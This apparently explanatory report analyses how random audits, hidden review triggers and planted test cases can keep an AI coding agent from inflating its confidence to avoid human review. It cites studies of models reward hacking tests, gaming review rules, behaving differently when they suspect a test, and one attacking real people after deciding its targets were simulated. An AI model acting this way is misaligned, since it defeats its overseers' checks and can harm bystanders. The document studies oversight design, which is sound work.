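In random review, engineers check a sample of the patches that the gate would let through. This can keep the agent from benefiting from false confidence, and it can show the company how many confident patches are wrong. The first use requires reviewing a certain share of the confident patches, while the second requires reviewing a certain number, however many the agent writes.

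### The audit rate that removes the gain

In the payoff model with full credit for unreviewed work, a high score gains 1 − p because it keeps a doubtful patch away from the engineers. Suppose they also check a random share a of the patches that pass the gate, and a wrong patch caught this way earns −F. A right patch still earns 1. A patch that passes now earns

p + (1 − p) × [1 − a × (1 + F)]

on average, and the same patch with a low score earns p. An honest low score is therefore at least as good when

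a ≥ 1/(1 + F).

The required audit rate doesn't depend on the patch's quality, because both the gain from avoiding review and the penalty arise only when the patch is wrong. The same rate therefore works for a patch with p = 0.4 and one with p = 0.7.

| Penalty F | Audit rate needed | Rate needed if random review misses half of the errors | Variance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 1 |
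| 4 | 20% | 40% | 4 |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 9 |
| 99 | 1% | 2% | 99 |

With F = 9 and 40 confident patches a day, the company needs to review four at random (10%), or eight if engineers miss half of the errors in these reviews but still find every error in the patches the gate sends them. If they miss half of those errors too, the required rate goes back to 10%, because a wrong patch with a low score then also has an even chance of earning 1.

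The formula also assumes that engineers never reject a correct patch, that the agent can't tell which of its confident patches they will review, and that training follows the average reward. The company also has to keep paying for audits even though they find almost nothing.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate how mistaken verdicts change the required audit rate in their model. If a violation gains 1 and getting caught loses 10, a perfect judge has to check 10% of answers. A judge who catches half the violations and wrongly condemns a tenth of good answers has to check 25%. The rate rises to about 31% if the solver also fails to carry out its intentions one time in ten, so that an attempt at a good answer sometimes produces a bad one.

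A company can also audit too much. Above the break-even rate, any patch that might be wrong earns more with a low score, even if it is sound, so training would slowly teach the agent to send everything to the engineers. One remedy is to deduct a small amount from the agent's reward for each patch the gate sends to review. With F = 9, an audit rate of 20% and a deduction of 0.25, a high score earns more only when p is above 0.75, which is the right threshold when an error wastes four times as long as a review. At an audit rate of 10%, the same deduction would backfire, because nothing would offset it and a high score would earn more for every patch.

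### Audit rates in training

Two recent experiments varied how often a resource-intensive check corrected a lighter one during training. In both, the model could cheat the lighter check, and neither involved confidence scores. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems. A solution earned 3.5 if it passed the tests and 0.5 if it failed, but the model could cheat by supplying its own tests. A caught cheat earned −2.5. If the rewards are rescaled so that failing earns 0 and passing earns 1, the penalty for a caught cheat is F = 1, and the formula gives a required audit rate of 50%.

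Random audits of 33% of the passing solutions barely helped. In the last 10 of 40 training steps, between 46% and 56% of all solutions were cheats, compared with 53% in a run without audits. The formula predicts this failure, though GRPO's normalisation may have contributed.

The same penalty worked when the researchers chose audits differently. Under GRPO, a cheat gets its biggest boost when few of the other attempts at the same problem pass. Auditing the problems with the fewest passing attempts first almost eliminated cheating within about ten steps, with about half as many audits. The formula treats all errors alike, so it can overstate how many audits a company needs if the company knows which errors training rewards most.

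They also tried auditing every passing solution while treating a caught cheat as an ordinary failure (F = 0), for which the formula gives a required audit rate of 100%. That rate is only the break-even point, so the reward doesn't push the policy away from cheating it has already learned. Three such runs ended with 21%, 8% and 1% of solutions still cheating.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports success at a lower audit rate. Its half-billion-parameter model replaced digits according to a set of rules, and the simple check looked only at the last two digits. Auditing 100%, 50% or 25% of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers and reduced cheating. These audits corrected the training update directly instead of imposing a penalty, so the formula doesn't give the rate they needed.

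### Threats and experience

A language model can respond to a warning in its instructions, much as the Danish taxpayers responded to letters threatening an audit. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a model programming tasks that could not be solved honestly, and the model often cheated. Adding one sentence to the prompt removed most of the cheating. Sentences announcing an AI reviewer, a human reviewer or a recording all worked, but so did one that only stated the norm, so the threat of detection may explain little of the drop.

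The same doubt applies to the spot checks in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026). One copy of GPT-4.1 played a trader who proposed a position with up to four checkable claims about it, such as that its risk was within the limit. Another played a risk manager who audited 30% of proposals. When an audit checked one random claim, 0.6% of the approved proposals broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when it checked all the claims. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the prospect of a spot check is enough to discipline the trader across the whole report.

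Another explanation is that GPT-4.1 probably had little inclination to lie as the trader, whatever the audit rate. In the one-claim condition no audit ever failed, so the trader was never penalized. Rule-breaking approvals also stayed below 1% in runs where the risk manager never audited. In a third condition the trader gained 2 from a bad approval and lost 1 if caught, which requires a detection rate of about 67% under the paper's deterrence formula. Audits reached only 30% of proposals, yet just 0.4% of approvals were bad. Each episode was also independent and no training took place, so the trader had no chance to learn that lying was usually rewarded.

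In training, by contrast, a penalty affects the model only when it is applied. Suppose a training batch contains 50 confident errors. At an audit rate of 10%, the chance that engineers catch none of them is about 0.5%. At an audit rate of 1%, that chance is about 60%, and when engineers catch none, the model gets full credit for all 50 errors.

### Why rare, large penalties teach badly

At the break-even rate, a caught error earns 1 + F less than an uncaught one, and 1 + F equals 1/a. The average loss per confident error is therefore always a × (1/a) = 1. Its variance is

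a × (1/a)² − 1 = 1/a − 1,

which is 9 at an audit rate of 10% and 99 at 1%.

Estimating the average loss with a standard error of 0.1 requires about 900 confident errors at the 10% rate, of which about 90 are audited, or 9,900 at the 1% rate, of which about 99 are audited. A lower rate with a larger penalty therefore saves no reviews for the same precision, and the agent makes eleven times as many confident errors while it learns.

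Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off directly in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to score highly with a reward model. They audited answers at random, replacing the reward model's score with one from a more accurate reward model and penalizing the answer if the first score had been much too high. They made the penalty larger when audits were rarer, so that the audit rate times the penalty was always 1. AI judges then compared the model's answers from before and after this training.

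| Audit rate | Size of fine | Share of comparisons won | Most negative training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% | −1.3 |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | −28.7 |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | −7.5 |

Across the audit rates tested, a tenfold increase in auditing added about 4 percentage points to the win rate. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this effect to a few heavily fined answers dominating each update when audits are rare. Frequent audits also put more accurate scores into the reward, which could have helped even without deterrence. But auditing at a 5% rate with no fine raised the win rate by only 1.4 points over no audits, so the scores probably explain only part of the difference.

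Some training algorithms also limit the effect of a large penalty. Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO's normalisation, the adjustment for one answer in a group of 16 cannot fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. Past a certain size, increasing the penalty barely affects the caught answer, while every other answer in the group gets a small boost, including undetected cheats. This is why the earlier calculation for groups of eight put the required rate at about 28% instead of 10%.

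Removing the normalisation corrects the average penalty, but individual penalties still vary at random. In a second task, Li and colleagues audited 28% of the passing answers and enlarged each penalty to make up for the missing audits. Without normalisation, cheating fell below 1%, but the model's solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of a model trained with their targeted audits. A model trained with every answer audited came within about two points of the targeted one, so most of the harm seems to have come from the random variation in penalties.

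A company could also reward accurate confidence instead of imposing fines. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents competed for two places by stating how confident they were in their contributions. When the prompt rewarded selection, stated confidence rose by 22 points, and 96% of the agents that would have fallen below the cutoff with honest reports claimed enough confidence to cross it. Adding a Brier score cut the rise to 7 points, but 52% still crossed, much as the bonus calculation predicts for patches just below a threshold.

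The paper's solution subtracts the value of selection from each agent's reward. It then audits a random sample of all contributions, at a rate that doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and divides each audited score by that rate. When agents could look up the expected reward for each possible report, the share crossing the cutoff fell from 75% with the Brier score alone to 0.8% with this solution. But at an audit rate of 10%, the variance of the rewards was 15 times its full-audit level in one task and 30 times in the other, and more than half of the rounds had no audit. The agents were prompted rather than trained, so they never had to learn from rewards this noisy.

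### Counting the errors that got through

Random review also lets the company estimate the errors missing from its records. In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, 900 went unreviewed, with 22.5 errors among them if the agent had improved and 80 if it had only learned to look certain. If engineers check a random 10% of the 900, they find about two errors in the first case and about eight in the second. Multiplying the number found by ten gives an estimate of the total among the 900.

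An estimate from one batch is rough, with a typical error of about 14 in the first case and 27 in the second, so the company might not be able to tell which case it is in. After ten batches, the expected totals are 225 and 800, with typical errors of about 45 and 85, and the company is unlikely to confuse the two.

When some patches are more likely to be reviewed than others, each audited patch is weighted by one divided by its probability of selection. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If the company audits half of its confident patches to the payments code and 5% of the rest, each audited payments patch counts as 2 patches and every other audited patch counts as 20.

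| | Confident patches | Audited | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments code | 100 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Everything else | 800 | 40 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 900 | 90 | 9 | | 36 |

The engineers found errors in 10% of the patches they opened, but the estimate for all confident patches is 36 out of 900, or 4%. The raw figure is too high because it comes mostly from the riskier group. Low audit rates also make the estimate sensitive to single errors. One more error found in the second row would raise it from 36 to 56.

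A second model can reduce this noise. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) start with a model's prediction for every output. For each audited output, they add the difference between the true result and the prediction, divided by the audit probability. The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it more precise. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, they also tried correcting an AI judge's verdicts with a single pair of error rates. The resulting success rate was off by nearly 25 percentage points for one agent, and none of 250 attempts ranked the four correctly. With random audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

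The confidence signal can help here even if it is badly calibrated. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sort outputs into confidence bands, draw a random sample from each and weight the results by the size of the band. They tested this on a large multiple-choice benchmark, where GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. With 200 graded answers, the accuracy estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each band's sample was proportional to its size, and by 4.6 points when every band got an equal share. The equal split did worse because most answers fell into a few bands. A company that devotes nearly all its reviews to low-scoring outputs has an even more lopsided sample, and learns very little about the high-confidence band, where inflated scores end up.

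Checking the estimate every day also raises the chance that the interval will miss the true rate at least once. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 runs in which someone recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 outputs. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the runs. A company that stops auditing on the first day its error rate looks low enough will often stop when the estimate is low by chance. Intervals designed for constant checking contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of the runs, but they are wider and are valid only if the model doesn't change while the checks continue.

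### Rare harms

Suppose engineers audit n confident patches at random and find no errors of a given serious kind. If the true error rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^n, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. After 30,000 clean audits, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

At an hour each, 30,000 audits would take one engineer about 15 years. At four audits a day, the company in the example would need more than 20 years, and it would have replaced the agent many times by then. If engineers recognise only half of the serious errors they review, 30,000 audits that find none bound the rate at 1 in 5,000. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 serious errors in a million patches.

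Random review needs far fewer audits if the company knows where a harm can occur. If only 5% of confident patches touch code where a serious error is possible, 1,500 clean audits of those patches bound the rate of serious errors among them at 1 in 500, which is 1 in 10,000 across all confident patches. The second bound depends on the company being right that the other 95% are harmless. For the worst errors, random review can't replace limits on what the agent can change.

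### Random review behind a second check

Many systems put another model between the agent and the reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues propose adding random review to such systems, although their training experiments didn't use it. An auditor model reads each submitted answer and may flag it as wrong. Every flagged answer goes to a judge, who may be a person, and each unflagged answer goes to the judge with a small probability ρ. The system makes the random draw only after the answer and the flag are fixed, so neither model can know the result in advance.

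If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both models can lose reward. The auditor therefore can't gain just by staying silent, as one did in an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They also warn against recording an answer as correct when it never reached the judge.

Every wrong answer now has at least a chance ρ of reaching the judge, but that may not be enough to deter errors. Suppose a bad answer gains 1 and getting caught loses 10. With ρ = 5% and an auditor that flags nothing, the average loss is 0.5, which is less than the gain. If the auditor flags 30% of wrong answers, the chance of reaching the judge rises to 33.5% and the average loss to 3.35. A good auditor can therefore reduce the need for random review. In a confidence gate, though, flagging often depends on the agent's own score, and training may drive the share of errors flagged toward zero. It is safer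 to set a random rate high enough to deter errors even if the gate catches nothing.

### More review where errors cost more

Suppose 20 of the 40 daily confident patches change the payments code, where an error wastes 40 hours. An error in one of the other 20 wastes four hours. In both groups, 2.5% of patches are wrong. F is 9, and the company can do eight random reviews a day.

| Payments audited | Others audited | Hours lost per day to missed errors | Does false confidence still pay? |
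|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 17.6 | No |
| 30% | 10% | 15.8 | No |
| 40% | 0% | 14.0 | Yes, outside payments |

The third plan looks cheapest only because the table holds the error rates fixed. If the company audits nothing outside the payments code, a doubtful patch to the rest of the code gains the full 1 − p by looking certain, so the error rate won't stay at 2.5%. The company also wouldn't notice the change, because reweighting the audited patches can't account for patches that have no chance of selection. The second plan audits the less important patches just often enough to remove that gain and uses the remaining audits where errors are expensive. But it leaves no margin for errors that the engineers miss, so a company with imperfect reviewers would need a higher minimum rate.

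A minimum audit rate also keeps the estimates usable. With a 10% minimum, an error found in one patch adds at most 10 to the estimated total, but with a 1% minimum it can add 100. Ameur and colleagues include such a minimum in their rule, which otherwise audits more where results are harder to predict. In their simulation the rule gained little, because uniform audits had a variance only about 8% above the best possible. Varying the rate matters more when the damage differs greatly between outputs or when errors are concentrated in a small group. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the second case, using an AI's labels for job postings. The AI missed 55% of the relevant postings, but a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of these. The paper recommends sampling both the postings the AI flagged and those it didn't, with extra checks where misses are likely.

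However, an agent can learn to exploit differences in review rates. If it can tell payments patches from others, training can teach it to put risky changes in files that engineers rarely open. Wang and colleagues saw a possible early sign of this. In one condition, they audited every answer on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, an excess of 3.7% compared with 0.1% under random audits, though the difference could be due to chance. The share of answers audited this way also grew from 5% to about 8% as the model changed, and each audit improved the model about as much as a random one did. In Chile, too, inspections reduced sales more when vendors couldn't predict the day. A company can vary its review rates by stakes and still choose patches at random within each group, so that even an agent that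 knows the rates can't tell which of its patches an engineer will open.

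## Can the review rule be kept secret from the model?

With random review, nobody knows which patches an engineer will open until the company makes the draw. Each draw is new, so past results don't help anyone predict the next one. A secret rule, such as a threshold of 0.75 that the company leaves out of the agent's instructions, stays the same for every patch, so every outcome can reveal a little about it.

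Choosing cases for review by a secret random draw still works when the agent knows everything else about the procedure, including the audit rate. If review instead depends on a confidence threshold, an agent that knows the threshold can avoid review whenever it controls its confidence score.

A hidden trigger is a condition for review that the company keeps from the agent. It can be based on a threshold or on a feature of the work, as in a rule that any patch changing more than three files goes to an engineer. A company can also use planted cases, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the real ones.

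### How fast a threshold leaks

Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent can see whether each patch went to review. A patch scored 0.5 shows which half of the range contains the threshold, and each further patch scored at the midpoint of the remaining range halves it again. After n patches the range is 1/2ⁿ wide, so seven patches narrow it to 1/128, or about 0.008.

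Rewards are a noisier source of information. If unreviewed patches get full credit, a reward of 0 proves that an engineer reviewed the patch, but a reward of 1 could mean either that the patch was right or that nobody checked it. If patches have a 40% chance of being right (p = 0.4), five reviewed ones in a row all earn 1 only about 1% of the time. Five rewards are therefore usually enough to replace one clear answer, and about 35 are enough to replace seven. With sound patches (p = 0.975), the same certainty takes about 1,300 rewards, which a training run can easily supply.

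### Adapting to a rule the model can't state

A policy can adapt to the rule during training without searching for it like this. Suppose the agent can fix a bug with a patch to two files or a patch to five, and each works 40% of the time. Under the hidden rule about files, the larger patch goes to review and earns 0.4 on average, while the smaller one skips review and earns 1. Training makes small patches more common, just as it made "90%" more common in the example with two confidence levels. The model may contain no representation of the gate, so "I don't know" could be a truthful answer if someone asked it for the rule.

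A model's failure to name the trigger is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't learned the rule. The company would learn more by tracking the share of patches that the rule exempts from review. That share could also rise because small patches are better, so the company would need to compare the agent with a copy trained under random review.

The model adapts to the review rule only through the reward, so if passing the gate doesn't increase the reward, the company doesn't need to hide the rule during training.

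### When hiding the rule backfires

Research on strategic classification studies rules for judging people who can spend effort or money to change how they appear. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when a decision-maker hides its rule and people estimate it from other people's results. They define the price of opacity as the error rate when the rule is hidden minus the error rate when the same rule is public. In their model, the decision-maker has chosen a rule that accounts for gaming, assuming that people will respond to the actual rule.

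One of their simulations shows how this can go wrong. Applicants to a bank have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those at 0 or above are qualified. Approval is worth 2 more than rejection, and raising a score by one point costs 1, so an applicant will raise their score by up to two points to get approved, though this doesn't make them better qualified. The bank allows for these increases by setting its bar at 2. If the bar is public, every qualified applicant below 2 raises their score to 2, no unqualified applicant finds the effort worthwhile, and the bank makes no mistakes.

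Suppose the bank hides the bar and applicants estimate it at 1.95 instead of 2. Qualified applicants below 1.95 raise their scores to that level, and the bank rejects them. Those between 1.95 and 2 think they already pass, so they do nothing and also fail. This error of 0.05 leads the bank to wrongly reject 48% of all applicants. If applicants instead estimate the bar at 2.05, only those between 0 and 0.05 give up, and the bank wrongly rejects 2%. If both estimates are equally likely, the price of opacity is about 25 percentage points.

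In the simulation, each applicant estimated the bar from a separate sample of results. The loss was about 50 points with very small samples and levelled off at about 30 with samples of around 100, even though the estimates were very accurate by then. Small errors matter so much because people who game a rule tend to do only just enough to pass.

Ghalme and colleagues also show that hiding the rule must increase errors if E, the share of people whose result changes because the rule is hidden, is more than twice e, the public rule's error rate. Hiding the rule corrects the result for at most a share e of people and makes it wrong for the rest of those affected, so the error rate rises by at least E − 2e. On 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper, it rose by about 9 percentage points with small samples and still by about 4 when each applicant had 4,096 examples to learn from.

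Although secrecy can hurt a decision-maker that has allowed for gaming, it can help one that hasn't. Suppose the bank in the example had ignored gaming and left its bar at 0. If the bar were public, unqualified applicants between −2 and 0 would move up and pass, and the bank would wrongly approve 48% of all applicants. If the bar were hidden and those applicants estimated it at −0.05, they would fall just short, and the bank would make no mistakes.

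Hiding the threshold of an ordinary confidence gate is useful because the gate makes no allowance for gaming. But secrecy helps only when the agent guesses too low, and training reinforces the scores that pass. If a company has already set the gate higher to allow for inflated scores, a low guess causes unnecessary reviews. In the earlier example with a bonus of 0.04, raising the gate to 1.0 made the agent claim 100% only for patches with p above 0.8. If the agent behaves as if the gate were at 0.95, it states 0.95 for every patch with p between 0.75 and 0.95. All of these patches go to review, including those above 0.8, which should have passed.

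### Responding to last month's rule

A company might change its hidden threshold regularly so that nobody has time to learn it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that judges people one at a time and can revise its rule after each one. People see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. Each passing round multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

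Hiding the current rule instead of publishing it can multiply the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by k, depending on the case. k is the largest number of starting positions from which people can end up looking the same. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10.

The factor k arises because the decision-maker learns less from each mistake when the rule is hidden. When the rule is public, a person who can't pass doesn't change their features, so the decision-maker sees the true features of anyone it wrongly rejects. When the rule is hidden, that person may have changed their features in the hope of passing, and their true features could be any of k possibilities.

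These results describe worst cases, and they assume that the decision-maker doesn't randomise and that some available rule would make no mistakes once people responded to it. The comparison with a coding agent is also incomplete, because publishing the current threshold doesn't affect a policy that learns only from rewards. But such a policy always responds to past rules, so a company that changes its threshold every month will review patches shaped by earlier thresholds.

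### Drawing the rule at random

A decision-maker can publish the odds of passing at each score and draw each result at random, instead of hiding a fixed rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Half the population has a score of 1 and is unqualified, and the other half has a score of 2 and is qualified. A person gains 1 unit of utility by passing and loses 0.5 by moving from 1 to 2. Any fixed rule is right half the time, because if only a score of 2 passes, everyone with a score of 1 moves to 2. Suppose instead that everyone with a score of 2 passes, along with a random half of those with a score of 1. Moving then raises the chance of passing by 0.5, which is worth exactly the 0.5 lost by moving. Nobody gains by moving, and the rule is right 75% of the time.

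The same idea works on the bonus calculation. There, a fixed gate at 0.8 with a bonus of 0.04 for passing made the agent state exactly 0.8 for every patch with p between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose the company instead draws a new threshold for each patch, evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, after the agent has stated its confidence c. Within that range, the chance of passing is 5 × (c − 0.7), so the part of the average reward that depends on c is

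−(c − p)² + 0.04 × 5 × (c − 0.7).

This is highest at c = p + 0.1, as long as that is no more than 0.9.

| True chance p | Stated, gate fixed at 0.8 | Passes | Stated, gate drawn from 0.7 to 0.9 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.80 | always | 0.62 | never |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | always | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | always | 0.85 | 75% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | always | 0.90 | always |

If an error wastes five times as much time as a review takes, the drawn gate cuts the average waste on patches between 0.6 and 0.8 from 0.5 hours each to about 0.14. It also preserves the order of most of these scores, which were all the same under the fixed gate. The calculation still assumes that someone grades every patch and that the bonus is the same for each.

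Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the case for randomness beyond one-dimensional scores. They consider a decision-maker that draws a new rule for every decision. The best random scheme can't be worse than the best fixed rule, since it could always pick that rule with certainty. They prove that the random scheme is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good fixed rules that people can't game at the same time.

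Random rules have the same commitment problem as audits. Once people behave honestly because of the randomness, the decision-maker would do better on each case by switching to the obvious fixed rule. Braverman and Garg prove that the decision-maker always has this incentive to abandon a random rule that outperforms every fixed one. They suggest adding noise to the information the decision-maker receives, because an institution may find it easier to limit its information than to ignore some of it.

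The timing of the random draw also matters, and secrecy is not always better. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) compares drawing the rule after people respond with drawing it beforehand and letting them see it. The decision-maker can guarantee much better results when people see the rule first. In the paper's model, an opponent chooses who arrives next. Randomness protects against that opponent, while openness makes the people who arrive easier to predict.

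Audits need the reverse order, with the draw coming after the agent has submitted both the patch and its score. Otherwise, the agent could be careful with only the patches that engineers will open.

### What secrecy is good for

Secrecy gives the company time. If it plans to replace the agent in three months, a rule that takes six months to leak is secret enough. The IRS benefits in the same way because its secret scores also leak slowly.

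A finished model may also see very few outcomes. If it has no memory between tasks and no access to routing records, the rule can stay hidden for as long as the model is in use. But the next version starts to learn the rule if the company trains it on rewards that depended on the gate.

Hiding the rule can also make gaming take more effort. Suppose ten features of an application might matter, only three do, and changing any one of the ten takes 0.3 units of effort. If passing is worth 1 unit, an applicant who knows which three matter can change them all for 0.9. An applicant who doesn't know would have to change all ten, which takes 3 units, more than passing is worth. Secrecy protects less against training, because each reward carries information about all ten features at once. People can also pool what they know. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German campaign that gathered data from the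 public to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring formula.

A decision-maker can partly disclose a rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes a model by Cohen and colleagues in which people start with shared beliefs about the rule and the decision-maker selectively releases information. The decision-maker can tell qualified people enough to pass without telling unqualified people enough to game the rule.

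Keeping the audit rate vague is less useful. Suppose a false claim stops being worthwhile at an audit rate of 10%. An agent that thinks the rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15% expects the same average loss as one that knows it is 10%, so the uncertainty alone doesn't deter false claims. It could deter people who overestimate the rate or dislike unknown odds, but it could also encourage people who underestimate the rate.

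### Planted cases

To plant a case, the company gives the agent a bug it already knows how to fix, or one it knows the agent usually gets wrong. It can then compare the patch and the stated confidence with the known answer, often by running an automatic test instead of using an hour of an engineer's time. Planted cases can also reveal errors in patches whose stated confidence is above the threshold.

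The method works only if the agent treats planted cases like real ones. Suppose it gives a false high mark to 20% of doubtful patches, but never when it suspects a test. The table shows what the company would measure if the agent suspected 75% of the planted cases.

| Real patches it suspects | False marks on planted cases | False marks in real work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% |
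| 75% | 5% | 5% |

The estimate from planted cases is wrong only to the extent that the agent suspects them more often than real ones. An agent that suspected both equally would behave the same way in both, so the estimate would be correct.

Penalties based on planted cases have a related weakness. If the agent can tell planted cases from real work, even without being able to explain how, training discourages false marks only on patches that resemble the planted ones. Errors on planted cases then fall, but false marks in real work can still earn full credit.

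### Models that suspect a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures don't show how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, as cheema points out.

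*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a planted task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it, 53% with it). Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the author's other planted tasks, but it cheated on a task from an ordinary benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a much stronger cue than a well-made planted case would give.

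A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The results may therefore depend on the model's guess about what the tester wants. A company whose agent guessed wrong on planted cases could overestimate the number of false marks in real work.

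Models can also mistake reality for a test. During a security evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't dismiss a false mark on a planted case just because the agent had guessed that the case was planted.

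Reading the agent's reasoning won't reliably show whether it suspects anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found that their internal signs of recognising a test didn't always match what they wrote. In one family of models, the signs were present before any fine-tuning and grew stronger with training on example answers. UK AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening in the models it tests before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, says some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

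A company can at least measure how recognisable its planted cases are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that compares transcripts from tests and real use to estimate how easily models can tell a given test from real use. The software company could build its planted cases from old customer bugs that its engineers have already fixed and checked, provided the agent hasn't seen the fixes in training. Random review of finished work is harder to recognise, because the bugs are real.
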